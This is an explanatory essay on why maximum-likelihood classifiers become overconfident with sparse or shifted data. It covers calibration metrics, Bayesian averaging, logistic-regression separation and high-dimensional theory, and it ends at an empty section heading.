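# Maximum likelihood point estimates and overconfidence in machine learning on sparse or shifted data

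## Maximum likelihood, confidence and how calibration is measured

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph or a patient's blood results, and assigns a probability to each possible answer. The probabilities depend on the program's parameters, which may number a handful in a simple risk score or billions in a large neural network. Training searches for parameter values that fit a set of examples with known answers. It nearly always ends with one setting of the parameters, and every later prediction uses it as if it were certainly right. Statisticians call this setting a point estimate, and the usual way to choose it is maximum likelihood.

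Point estimates work well when examples are plentiful and later cases resemble them. When examples are few, many different parameter settings fit about equally well, and choosing one ignores how their predictions differ. When later cases differ from the examples, for instance because they come from another hospital, camera or year, a setting that fitted the old cases may be wrong about the new ones, and the output may not show it. Either problem can make the model overconfident, meaning that it gives its top answers higher probabilities than the rate at which they turn out to be right. People will probably check a wrong answer given at 55% but not one given at 99%.

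### Fitting one setting

The likelihood of a parameter setting is the probability it gives to the data that actually turned up. For independent examples this is a product with one factor per example, and the maximum likelihood estimate is the setting that makes the product as large as possible. Products of thousands of small numbers are awkward to work with, so people take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum and leaves the best setting where it was. Flip the sign and the sum becomes a loss to minimise:

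log loss = −Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w)

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ its true answer and w the parameters. The loss for a case is 0 if the model gave the true answer probability 1, about 0.69 if it gave it one half, and about 4.6 if it gave it 1%, with no upper limit. This loss is also called cross-entropy or negative log likelihood. It is the standard training loss for classifiers, so most people who train a neural network are doing maximum likelihood, whether or not they use the term. For numerical predictions with bell-shaped noise of fixed width, the same steps lead to squared error.

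There is a good reason to train on log loss. If an answer's true probability is q and the model gives it p, the average log loss is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = q. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the general form of this textbook result: expected log loss is lowest only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. A sufficiently flexible model that minimised log loss over the whole population would therefore not be overconfident. But training minimises the loss over a sample, where the answer's observed frequency replaces q and may differ from it.

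If a coin lands heads three times in three tosses, the likelihood is θ³, where θ is the probability of heads. This is largest at θ = 1, so the maximum likelihood estimate gives tails zero probability, even though a fair coin lands heads three times in a row one time in eight. If the fourth toss is tails, its log loss is −log 0, which is infinite, and the average log loss stays infinite however well later tosses are predicted.

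In the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) attributes overconfidence partly to the training labels, which are all zeros and ones, so the loss pulls probabilities towards 1. That fits the example of the three tosses, but 0-or-1 labels cannot be the full explanation. If a coin lands heads 700 times in 1,000 tosses, the maximum likelihood estimate is 0.7, although every label is a zero or a one. The estimate becomes extreme when there are so few examples that they all happen to agree, or when the model has enough freedom to fit them one by one, as in logistic regression with many inputs per observation.

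A common defence is to penalise extreme settings. The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate does this by adding a second term to the log likelihood, the logarithm of a prior distribution p(w) that records which settings seemed plausible before the data came in:

MAP estimate = the w that maximises log p(D | w) + log p(w)

Here D is the training data. A Gaussian prior centred on zero turns the second term into a penalty on the sum of the squared parameters, known in neural networks as weight decay. For the coin, a prior proportional to θ(1 − θ) favours values near 1/2. Multiplying it by the likelihood gives θ⁴(1 − θ), which peaks at 4/5, a far more sensible estimate than the maximum likelihood value of 1.

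A penalty can therefore help, but its effect depends on the prior behind it. With a flat prior, which favours no value of θ over another, the second term is a constant and the MAP estimate returns to 1. Whatever the prior, a MAP estimate is still a single setting of θ. Wilson (2019), in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, does not call the method Bayesian, even with a prior, because it relies entirely on one hypothesis.

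### Averaging over all the settings

The alternative is to keep every setting and weight it. Bayes' rule gives each setting a posterior probability p(w | D), proportional to its prior probability times its likelihood. The prediction is then an average:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

The right-hand side averages the predictions for the new input x over all settings w, weighting each prediction by the probability of its setting given the data. A point estimate is the special case in which a single w has all the weight.

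With a flat prior on the coin, the posterior density after three heads is 4θ³, and the mean of θ is ∫ θ · 4θ³ dθ = 4/5. The MAP estimate from the same data and prior is 1. Using the mean instead reduces the log loss on a tail from infinity to −log(1/5), or about 1.6. Wilson makes the general point that a flat prior has no effect on a search for the best setting but can have a large effect on an average over settings.

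After n heads in n tosses the averaged answer is (n + 1)/(n + 2), a case of Laplace's eighteenth-century rule of succession. After 300 heads in 300 tosses it is 301/302, about 0.997. The maximum likelihood estimate is still 1, so the gap between the two has closed from 0.2 to about 0.003. (A tail would still cost 5.7 under one and infinity under the other. Log loss is unforgiving about certainty.)

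The gap closes because the posterior narrows as data come in. Simeone and Romano (2025) write in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* that, under suitable conditions, the posterior concentrates around the model setting that best fits the true distribution. If no setting describes the world correctly, the posterior still narrows around the best one available, which may fit poorly.

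Averaging also separates two sources of uncertainty about the fourth toss. With heads at probability 0.8, the variance of the next toss is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. About 0.133 of that is noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain, on average, for someone who knew θ. With real data, noise includes errors and disagreements in the labels, such as two doctors reading the same scan differently. The other 0.027, one sixth of the total, is parameter uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing θ. More tosses shrink parameter uncertainty towards zero but don't reduce the coin's own randomness. A point estimate sets parameter uncertainty to zero, and after three heads the maximum likelihood estimate of θ = 1 sets the noise to zero as well.

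The boundary between noise and uncertainty that more data could reduce is less firm than the arithmetic suggests. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) call the split a modelling convention, since the same variability can fall on either side depending on the model and its inputs. If the inputs include the force and angle of each toss, a model could learn part of what counted as noise from more data.

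Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a neural network, because it has millions of parameters or more and there is no formula for the posterior. Practitioners instead find a modest number of parameter settings that all fit the data well and average their predictions. A popular way to do this is with a deep ensemble, which trains several networks from different random starts and averages the probabilities they give. Wilson regards this as a rough approximation of the same integral that uses a few well-placed points in place of the whole posterior. Experiments are needed to show how much of the improvement in the coin example remains with this approximation.

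### Comparing confidence with accuracy

Nobody knows the true probability that a particular patient has a disease. What people can observe is whether the patient turned out to have it, so any check on stated probabilities has to work on groups of cases. Call the probability of the top-ranked answer the model's confidence. A model is calibrated, in the definition Guo and colleagues use, if

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

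Out of 100 predictions made at 0.8, about 80 should be right. One wrong answer at 0.8 refutes nothing.

This definition is the weakest of several because it considers only the top answer. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, describe two stricter ones. Classwise calibration requires the probabilities for each class to match that class's frequency. Joint calibration requires the whole list of probabilities to match the class frequencies at once. A diagnostic model could pass the top-answer test even if the 5% it gives to a rare cancer, which may be the number the doctor needs, is badly wrong.

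A reliability diagram shows how well a model is calibrated. Analysts sort predictions into bins by confidence, say ten bins of width 0.1, and plot each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The same model can be overconfident at one end of the scale and underconfident at the other. Guo and colleagues warn that the plot does not show how many cases each bin holds, so a point far below the diagonal may be based on very few.

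The expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number. It averages the distance between accuracy and confidence over the bins, weighting each bin by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

For example, a model makes 60 of 100 predictions at confidence 0.95 and gets 51 right, an accuracy of 0.85. It makes the other 40 at confidence 0.65 and gets 26 right, an accuracy of 0.65. The gaps between confidence and accuracy in these two bins are 0.10 and 0, so the expected calibration error (ECE), their weighted average, is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap, 0.10.

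ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. The signed confidence gap, which is average confidence minus overall accuracy, shows which predominates. Here it is 0.83 − 0.77 = +0.06, the same as the ECE, because all the calibration error is in the same direction. But errors in opposite directions can cancel. If 32 of the 40 less confident predictions had been right, average confidence and accuracy would both be 0.83 and the signed gap would be zero, while the ECE would have doubled to 0.12. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists this kind of cancellation as the main fault of a similar overall measure, the ratio of expected to observed cases. The signed gap and ECE are therefore most useful together.

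Overconfidence and underconfidence can also cancel out within an ECE bin. In the second version of the example, putting all 100 predictions into a single bin from 0.5 to 1 lowers the ECE from 0.12 to zero without any change to the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) lists this dependence on an arbitrary choice of bins as one of the measure's basic deficiencies.

Small test sets also distort ECE. If a perfectly calibrated model has 25 cases in a bin at confidence 0.8, the accuracy in that bin will differ from 0.8 by about 0.06 on average through chance alone, which is as large as the total error in the worked example. Because ECE uses absolute distances, chance errors in different bins don't cancel out. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) confirmed the effect on simulated models whose true calibration was known,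 and found that the bias increases as the model gets better. An ECE of 0.05 from a few hundred patients is therefore weak evidence about a model's calibration.

### A perfect score for knowing nothing

A classifier can have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero even if it can't distinguish one case from another. Suppose 30% of the patients at a clinic have a disease, and a model gives every patient a 30% chance of having it. It always predicts "no disease" with a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time, so its ECE is zero apart from sampling variation. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out this limitation in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, but still use ECE because it is popular and intuitive. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, repeats the warning.

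Expected calibration error (ECE) can favour an uninformed forecaster over one who reports the true probabilities. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) considers events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 gets an ECE that shrinks towards zero as cases accumulate. Without binning, a forecaster who reports each true probability exactly gets an ECE of at least 1/3, because every forecast is different and is compared with a single outcome of 0 or 1. Hartline and colleagues show that the constant forecast does at least as well as the truthful one on every earlier calibration measure they know of. Their replacement splits the forecasts in two at a random threshold, squares the total error on each side and averages over thresholds. On that measure, reporting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected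 error. But a constant forecast at the base rate is also calibrated, so its error still vanishes as the sample grows, and calibration, however it is measured, cannot distinguish an informed forecaster from an uninformed one.

A scoring rule is strictly proper if its expected value is best only when the forecast equals the true probability. Log loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. With several classes, the squared differences are added up over the classes. The table gives these scores in the worked example for the event "the top answer is right". It compares the original 100 predictions with a model that gives the same answers at a constant confidence of 0.77 and a corrected model that replaces 0.95 with 0.85. Lower scores are better.

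| Confidence given | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.65 (original) | 0.77 | 0.06 | 0.174 | 0.555 |
| 0.77 for every case | 0.77 | 0 | 0.177 | 0.539 |
| 0.85 and 0.65 (corrected) | 0.77 | 0 | 0.168 | 0.513 |

ECE does not distinguish the last two rows. Both proper scores correctly rank the corrected model first. The Brier score ranks the overconfident original above the constant, while log loss ranks it below because the original gives nine wrong answers at 0.95, each with a log loss of about 3.0. Ovadia and colleagues describe the drawback of log loss as putting what can be too much emphasis on extreme probabilities, though anyone worried about confident errors may see that emphasis as a merit. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) cites earlier work showing that scoring rules can rank the same models differently, and cautions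 that high accuracy can give a model a low loss even when it is poorly calibrated.

Breaking the score into parts partly avoids this problem. Perez-Lebel and colleagues divide the expected value of any strictly proper score into a calibration loss, a grouping loss and an irreducible loss. The irreducible loss is the noise that would remain even with perfect probabilities. The grouping loss arises when cases with different true probabilities receive the same predicted probability. In the table, miscalibration adds 0.6 × 0.10² = 0.006 to the original model's Brier score. The constant model has no calibration loss, but it has a grouping loss of about 0.010 because it gives the same probability to answers that were right 85% of the time and answers that were right 65% of the time.

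The same thing happens outside toy examples. *RCProb* (2026) compares methods for turning large collections of decision trees into readable rules. The method with the lowest ECE gave probabilities low enough to nearly match its accuracy on average (0.723 against 0.717), but its Brier score and log loss were much worse than those of the other methods.

### The same model in a different population

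Grouping loss becomes a practical problem when the population changes. Perez-Lebel and colleagues give the example of a calibrated classifier that assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a set of people, 60% of whom have cancer. Within that set, the cancer rate could be 100% in one subgroup and 20% in another, so the score would match the overall rate but be wrong for the people in both subgroups.

A model's calibration can change when the mix of cases changes. For example, a model might give confidence 0.8 to every case from two equally common groups, with answers that are always right in the first group and right 60% of the time in the second. Overall accuracy is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, so the model is perfectly calibrated. If the second group grows to 90% of cases, accuracy falls to 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64, while confidence stays at 0.8. The model is then overconfident by 0.16, even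 though none of its parameters changed. If the first group had grown instead, the model would have become underconfident.

A model is therefore calibrated only with respect to a particular distribution of cases, and *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) includes that distribution in its formal definition of calibration. If one knows the groups, one can predict how much damage a change in their mix will do. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) shows that the effect depends on how far the proportions move, how much the groups differ and whether the move is towards the harder group. In this example, the proportions move by 0.4 and the groups differ by 0.4, which gives the 0.16 (0.4 × 0.4).

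More data from the old mix would not have helped if the inputs contain nothing that tells the two groups apart. A million more cases would only confirm 0.8, and the model would appear well calibrated on a fresh test set from the same mix. Averaging over parameters would not help either, because the Bayesian average differs from a point estimate only to the extent that the posterior is spread out, and after a million cases it would be concentrated near 0.8. Averaging helps in the coin example, where there is too little data, but in the two-group case the data are ample and describe the wrong population. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by one number chosen on held-out data, would not fix the problem either if the held-out data come from the old mix.

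If the inputs do differ between the groups but the model fails to use the difference, old data can reveal the weakness before any shift occurs. Perez-Lebel and colleagues built an estimator of this grouping loss that takes cases with similar confidence, divides them into regions by their inputs and compares accuracy across the regions. It gives a lower bound because it misses differences within a region. They found substantial grouping loss in pretrained image and language networks, notably on shifted data. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) later reported it in large language models.

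Subpopulation shift is a kind of distribution shift in which the proportions of fixed groups change. In covariate shift, another kind, the inputs change but the relation between input and label does not, as when photographs of dogs become blurrier but should still be labeled "dog". A model that gave exactly the right probability for every input would stay calibrated under covariate shift. Real models give approximately the right probabilities for inputs like their training data, but the new inputs may be different, so the models may become miscalibrated.

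In label shift, classes become more or less common while the cases within each class look the same as before. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a mosquito bite, which is a nuisance in a European summer and a possible sign of malaria in parts of Africa. By Bayes' rule, the correct odds for each case change by exactly the same factor as the overall odds of the class. If a disease affected half the training patients and affects one in ten at a new clinic, that factor is 1/9, so a score of 0.8 (odds of 4 to 1) should become odds of 4 to 9, or about 0.31. Someone who knows the new prevalence can make this correction without retraining. Uncorrected scores are wrong, and the errors differ between groups if prevalence changes only in some of them. In the experiments of *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026), a shift in prevalence widened the difference in average bias between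 demographic groups for every method tested.

Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and label. For example, if a hospital revises its criteria for a diagnosis, the same record can get a different label. Unlabelled data cannot reveal this change, because the inputs can look the same as before.

Whether a change in the data counts as covariate shift or concept shift can depend on which variables were recorded. If the inputs include the group, the two-group example is a covariate shift, and a model that had learned probabilities of 1.0 for one group and 0.6 for the other would still be correct. Without the group, the same change is a concept shift, because the correct probability for an unchanged input falls from 0.8 to 0.64.

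## What theory proves about models fitted to few observations

A model fitted to few examples can be overconfident even when every new case comes from the same population as the training data. For a few simple models, the size of the error can be derived mathematically, without experiments.

### Five measurements and the next one

Suppose five measurements come from a normal distribution with unknown mean and standard deviation, and someone wants an interval that will contain the sixth with probability 95%. Maximum likelihood sets the mean to the sample average m and the standard deviation to

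σ̂ = √( Σ (xᵢ − m)² ÷ 5 )

A normal variable lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time, so substituting the fitted mean m and standard deviation σ̂ gives the interval m ± 1.96σ̂. Its coverage, the share of cases in which it contains the true value, is well below 95%.

The distance from the sixth measurement to m has variance σ²(1 + 1/5), where σ is the true standard deviation and the extra fifth comes from the error in m. Let s be the sample standard deviation with a divisor of 4 instead of 5, which makes s² right on average. Then

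t = (x₆ − m) ÷ (s√(1 + 1/5))

follows Student's t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal. Because σ̂ = s√(4/5), the sixth measurement falls inside the interval exactly when t lies between −1.60 and 1.60, where 1.60 is 1.96 × √(4/6). The probability of that is 0.815. So the "95%" interval covers about 82% and misses almost four times as often as it should, whatever the true mean and standard deviation.

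Adding the corrections one at a time shows where the missing coverage went. Using s in place of σ̂ raises it to 85%, and allowing for the error in m raises it to 88%. The remaining 7 points, the largest share, come from treating the standard deviation as known. Five measurements sometimes happen to lie close together, and the fitted interval is then far too narrow. The t interval allows for this by replacing 1.96 with 2.776, the matching cutoff for the t distribution:

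m ± 2.776 s√(1 + 1/5)

This gives an interval of 3.40σ̂ on each side, which is 73% wider than the original and covers exactly 95%. Bayesian averaging gives the same interval if the prior is flat in the mean and in the logarithm of the standard deviation. As in the coin example, the difference shrinks with more data. The plug-in interval covers about 92% with 20 measurements and 94.5% with 100.

The t interval's 95% coverage is an average over many samples of five, so an unlucky sample still gives an interval that is too short. The calculation also assumes that the measurements are normally distributed.

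### When the training data split perfectly

Few models have such a tidy correction. Logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results, usually with a constant called the intercept. The total is the logit, an unbounded score that the sigmoid function turns into a probability:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−logit))

A logit of 0 gives 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88 and a logit of 5 gives 0.993.

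Suppose a logistic regression with a single coefficient w and no intercept is fitted to four patients whose test values are −2, −1, 1 and 2, and only the two with positive values have the disease. Every positive w puts all four patients on the correct side of 0.5, and a larger w always fits better. The total log loss is 0.88 at w = 1, 0.014 at w = 5 and 0.0001 at w = 10. It approaches zero but never reaches it, so there is no best w, and an optimiser keeps increasing w until a stopping rule ends the search. Over the same three values of w, the predicted risk for a new patient with a test value of 0.5 rises from 0.62 to 0.92 to 0.993. As w grows without limit, the predicted risk approaches 0 for every negative test value and 1 for every positive one.

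Statisticians call this separation. According to *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models* (2009), it is surprisingly common in applied work, especially when the inputs are yes-or-no variables. It can occur even without a strong real pattern in the data. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, describe when it occurs in large data sets with independent Gaussian inputs. If the labels are coin flips, a perfect split is almost certain once there are more than half as many variables as observations. If the inputs do predict the outcome, it takes fewer variables.

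Firth's penalty, which David Firth proposed in 1993, keeps the coefficients finite by adding half the logarithm of the determinant of the Fisher information to the log likelihood. For the four patients, the Fisher information is the sum of xᵢ²pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the predicted risk of patient i. As w grows, every pᵢ approaches 0 or 1, so the information approaches zero and its logarithm falls without limit. This fall outweighs the ever smaller gain in likelihood. *Existence of Firth's modified estimates in binomial regression models* (2023) notes that the result is a MAP estimate under a standard prior, the Jeffreys prior, and that Firth's original argument for a finite estimate was intuitive. Kosmidis and Firth (2018) later studied the question formally in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*.

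In *Biases in Inverse Ising Estimates of Near-Critical Behaviour* (2023), physicists used regressions of this kind to estimate the strength of interactions between magnetic spins. Separation at low temperature drove the largest estimates to about 400, and Firth's penalty reduced them to about 4.

For the four patients, Firth's penalty gives w = 1.38 and a risk of 0.67 at a test value of 0.5. A Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 2.5 gives w = 1.98 and a risk of 0.73. Both are more sensible than a risk of 1, but the data hardly help to choose between them. The data are good evidence that w is positive but almost no evidence for 2 over 20, so the prior largely determines how confident the predictions are. The 2009 paper on default priors recommends a Student t prior that is vague enough for routine use and whose scale can be interpreted directly in terms of the coefficients.

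More recently, *Proportional-limit asymptotics for Diaconis-Ylvisaker-penalised logistic regression with fitted intercept* (Sterzinger, 2026) replaces each label Y with αY + (1 − α)q, where q is a prior guess at the probability and α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.9 and q = 0.5, the ones become 0.95 and the zeros 0.05. Ordinary software can then fit the model. A finite solution exists whenever no input is an exact combination of the others, because infinite coefficients no longer match the labels.

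### Five observations per variable

Separation is the extreme case, but coefficients also come out too large when the maximum likelihood estimate exists and the software reports no problem. Sur and Candès simulated 4,000 observations of 800 independent Gaussian variables, a ratio of five observations per variable, which is reasonably safe according to some textbook advice. They scaled the true coefficients so that the logits had a variance of 5, which puts about 95% of the true probabilities between 0.011 and 0.989.

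The estimates centred on 1.499 times the true coefficients. If every logit grows by that factor, a true probability of 0.73 (a logit of 1) becomes 0.82, and one of 0.88 (a logit of 2) becomes 0.95. Probabilities below one half move towards zero in the same way.

The estimates also vary more than classical theory predicts. In a second simulation with the same signal strength, half of the 800 coefficients were exactly zero. Over 10,000 repetitions, the estimates of these zero coefficients had a standard deviation of about 4.75, compared with the predicted 2.66. For a variable with no effect, the usual significance test gave a p-value below 5% in 10.8% of runs, when it should do so in about 5%.

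Sur and Candès derived both numbers from a system of three equations that depends only on the ratio of variables to observations and on the variance of the true logits. With 10 observations per variable, the inflation factor falls to 1.168, and it approaches 1 as the ratio approaches zero. The factor increases with the variance of the true logits. The theory assumes Gaussian inputs, but the same factor of 1.499 fitted a simulation in which every variable took only three values, as genetic variants do.

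### The length and the angle of the fitted weights

Together, the inflation and the noise determine how overconfident the predictions are. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, express this with a formula that treats the list of coefficients as an arrow in space. Let L be the length of the true arrow, L̂ the length of the fitted one and θ the angle between them. The inputs are independent standard Gaussians and there is no intercept. Among cases to which the model gives probability p, the overconfidence is

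p − E[ sigmoid( (L/L̂) cos θ · logit(p) + L sin θ · Z ) ]

where logit(p) is the logit that the sigmoid turns into p, Z is a standard normal variable and E is the average over Z.

The formula comes from splitting the true arrow into a part along the fitted arrow and a part at right angles to it. The first part contributes (L/L̂) cos θ · logit(p) to a case's true logit, which is determined by the fitted logit. The second part contributes L sin θ · Z, which is independent of the fitted logit. The expectation is therefore the average true probability of the cases to which the model assigned probability p.

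In Sur and Candès's first simulation, L is √5, or about 2.24. Their theory implies that L̂ is about 3.97 and the angle about 32 degrees. The formula gives the following true frequencies for these values and for those at 10 observations per variable.

| Probability from the fitted model | True frequency, 10 observations per variable | True frequency, 5 observations per variable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
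| 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.85 |

With five observations per variable, events to which the model assigns a 99% probability happen only about 85% of the time, even though the model is correctly specified, fitted to 4,000 cases and tested on the same population.

A model can have coefficients that are right on average and still make overconfident predictions. Dividing all the coefficients by 1.499 removes their bias, but events that the model puts at 95% still happen only 84% of the time, because the coefficient vector still points in the wrong direction. Rough calibration requires dividing the logits by about 2.6.

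The formula also covers separation, where L̂ goes to infinity. The first term then vanishes, and the true frequency becomes one half for every p strictly between 0 and 1. Nearly all cases get a probability close to 0 or 1, and the few that get 0.75 lie almost exactly on the boundary between the classes, where both classes are equally likely. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) derives the corresponding limits for classifiers that separate two Gaussian groups with the widest possible margin.

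### Overconfidence in a correct model

The main theorem of Bai and colleagues concerns the direction of the error. Suppose a logistic model generated the data, with d variables and n observations, and both numbers grow while d/n stays at some small value. Unpenalised logistic regression is then overconfident at every p between 0.5 and 1, and for small d/n the overconfidence is roughly

Cₚ × d/n

where Cₚ is a positive number that depends on p and the strength of the signal. The average calibration error also shrinks in proportion to d/n, which is faster than the √(d/n) that an earlier bound implied. The proportionality holds only for small ratios. In the table, doubling d/n from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the overconfidence at 0.95 from about 0.08 to 0.20.

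The proof starts from the length-and-angle formula. The equations of Sur and Candès show that L̂ and θ converge to fixed values as the data grow, and Bai and colleagues work out how those values change when d/n is small. They find two contributions. The first comes from the excess length and the wrong angle, and always pushes towards overconfidence. The second comes from the curvature of the sigmoid, which flattens out above 0.5, so a random increase in the logit raises the probability by less than an equal decrease lowers it. Uncertainty about the true logit therefore lowers the average true probability below the probability computed from the fitted logit.

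This theorem shows that a model can be overconfident even if it can't memorise its training data, although people often blame overconfidence on memorisation. The model in the theorem has far fewer parameters than observations and exactly the right form. In simulations with 100 variables and between 400 and 10,000 observations, the measured curves closely matched the theory. Bai and colleagues also fitted logistic regression to 25,000 small photographs from five classes, with 3,072 pixel values each. The model was overconfident on the real labels, and more so on artificial labels drawn from a logistic model. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs, but these results suggest that the effect doesn't depend on them.

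The result is different in classical statistics, where d stays fixed while n grows. The calibration error at a given p is then about as likely to be negative as positive, and its typical size is of order 1/√n. The two results are compatible if the error has a systematic part of order d/n and a random part of order 1/√n, which Bai and colleagues expect but have not proved. With 5 variables and 1,000 observations, d/n is 0.005 and 1/√n is about 0.03, so chance may well decide whether a particular fit is overconfident or underconfident. With 200 variables, d/n is 0.2 and the systematic part is likely to dominate. The theorem is therefore mainly relevant to models with many variables, and has little bearing on a risk score with five inputs.

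Nor is overconfidence a law for all correctly specified models. Bai and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with another function that rises from 0 to 1:

½ + (z − sin z) ÷ 4π, for z between −2π and 2π

Just above z = 0 this curve bends upwards, so uncertainty about z raises the average probability there. The fitted model was underconfident, but only for probabilities between 0.50 and 0.51. This range could in principle be wider, but it can't include every p above 0.5, because any curve that levels off at 1 has to flatten somewhere. The counterexample shows that fitted models are not always overconfident, but it changes little in practice.

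### What a penalty repairs

The theorem does not cover fitting with a penalty, which is what most people do. *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) adds a penalty on the sum of the squared coefficients and compares the result with full Bayesian averaging. The paper draws labels from a probit model, which replaces the sigmoid with the cumulative normal curve, and true coefficients from a Gaussian prior.

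Bayesian averaging is exactly calibrated in this setting, at every level of p, because its prediction is the expected true probability given the data. Among the cases that receive a prediction of 0.8, for example, the true probabilities average 0.8. This holds only if the averaging uses the prior and the noise level that generated the data, which nobody knows outside a simulation.

The two methods are almost equally accurate. With 10 observations per variable and moderate noise, the Bayesian average gets 17.3% of new cases wrong and unpenalised logistic regression 17.4%, compared with 14.8% when the true coefficients are known. But the logistic fit is overconfident, and some calibration error would remain even with unlimited data, because the model assumes a sigmoid and the labels were not generated from one. In one noisy example the error levels off at about 0.001, which is too small to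 matter but shows that the d/n rule depends on having the right model.

As the penalty grows, overconfidence shrinks and eventually turns into underconfidence. Practitioners usually try several penalty strengths and keep the one that does best on held-out data. Clarté and colleagues found that choosing the penalty by fewest errors or by lowest log loss gives almost the same test accuracy but different calibration. In most of the settings they examined, the penalty chosen by log loss left the model much less overconfident than the one chosen by errors, though the order reversed with plenty of data and noisy labels.

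A second paper by the same group, *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022), separates the number of parameters from the number of inputs. It studies a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting values, so only the second layer learns. With two observations per input, the unpenalised fit is most overconfident near the point where the network has just enough parameters to separate the training data. Beyond that point, adding parameters improves calibration with the same data. This limits how far the d/n rule generalises, because the rule comes from a model with as many parameters as inputs.

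The same study shows that averaging over parameters doesn't guarantee calibration. When the researchers set the width of the prior by minimising classification errors, Bayesian averaging was as accurate as the point estimate, and both were consistently overconfident. When they chose the width that made the training data most probable, the calibration error was close to zero, but the model made somewhat more errors. They also tested the Laplace approximation, which requires less computation than full averaging and places a bell-shaped distribution around the point estimate. It always lowers confidence, so it helps an overconfident model but makes a calibrated one underconfident.

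Temperature scaling did better. Clarté and colleagues applied it after choosing the penalty that gave the fewest errors, which kept the best accuracy and reduced the calibration error at a confidence of 0.75 to around 0.1 percentage points. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) recommends the same order in its subtitle, "Refine, Then Calibrate". It splits the log loss of penalised logistic regression into a calibration error and a refinement error, the part that recalibration can't remove, and tracks both as the penalty varies.

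Li and Sur (2025) prove in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification* that this kind of repair can work when there are as many variables as observations. They estimate the angle in the length-and-angle formula from the data, then replace each predicted probability with the average true probability that the formula gives. The corrected probabilities are calibrated in the limit, and no other function of the fitted logit comes closer to the true probabilities. They also show that Platt scaling, which multiplies the logit by one fitted number and adds another, approaches the same correction as the held-out set grows. Their proof for Platt scaling assumes a probit model, which the sigmoid closely resembles.

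Platt scaling needs a large enough held-out set, which is hard to arrange when data are scarce. In a simulation with 1,000 observations and 2,000 variables, Platt scaling with 100 held-out cases failed to calibrate the model. Li and Sur also trained a classifier on 300 images, using 512 features from a pretrained network and simulated labels. Platt scaling reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.124 to 0.056 with 100 held-out cases and to 0.026 with 500. An ECE of 0.026 is good, but reaching it took more labelled cases than training did, and someone with 800 might prefer to train on most of them.

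Correcting by the angle gave an ECE of 0.020 without held-out cases, but this result depended on the true angle, which Li and Sur supplied because their estimator was unstable on real inputs. Sterzinger extends the theory to penalised models with an intercept and obtains a similar correction. The correction depends on unknown quantities such as the true signal strength, for which the paper proposes an estimator that is accurate in large samples.

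### Calibrated on average, wrong case by case

Even a perfect correction of this kind fixes only the average probability among cases with the same prediction. In the example with 800 variables, the cases that the model predicts at 0.95 have an average true probability of 0.75. Their true logits vary around 1.40 with a standard deviation of 1.20, so the middle two-thirds of the true probabilities run from about 0.55 to 0.93. Relabelling all these cases as 0.75 makes the group calibrated, but some patients in it still have a true probability near 0.5 and others above 0.9. This variation within the group is the grouping loss described in the previous section, and its size is known in this example.

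Some of that spread is unavoidable, because 4,000 cases are too few to learn 800 coefficients exactly. To isolate the avoidable part, Clarté and colleagues compared the logistic fit with the exact Bayesian average, which makes the best possible use of the same data. Among cases with the same logistic probability, the Bayesian probabilities varied much less than the true ones, so most of the spread in their examples came from the shortage of data. Choosing the penalty to minimize log loss rather than errors increased the avoidable spread, making confidence in individual cases less reliable even where this choice improved calibration.

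In the two-layer network, temperature scaling largely removed this conflict. After scaling, the penalty chosen to minimize errors gave about the same calibration as the one chosen to minimize log loss, and its predicted probabilities were less spread out around the Bayesian ones.

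## What theory proves about inputs far from the training data

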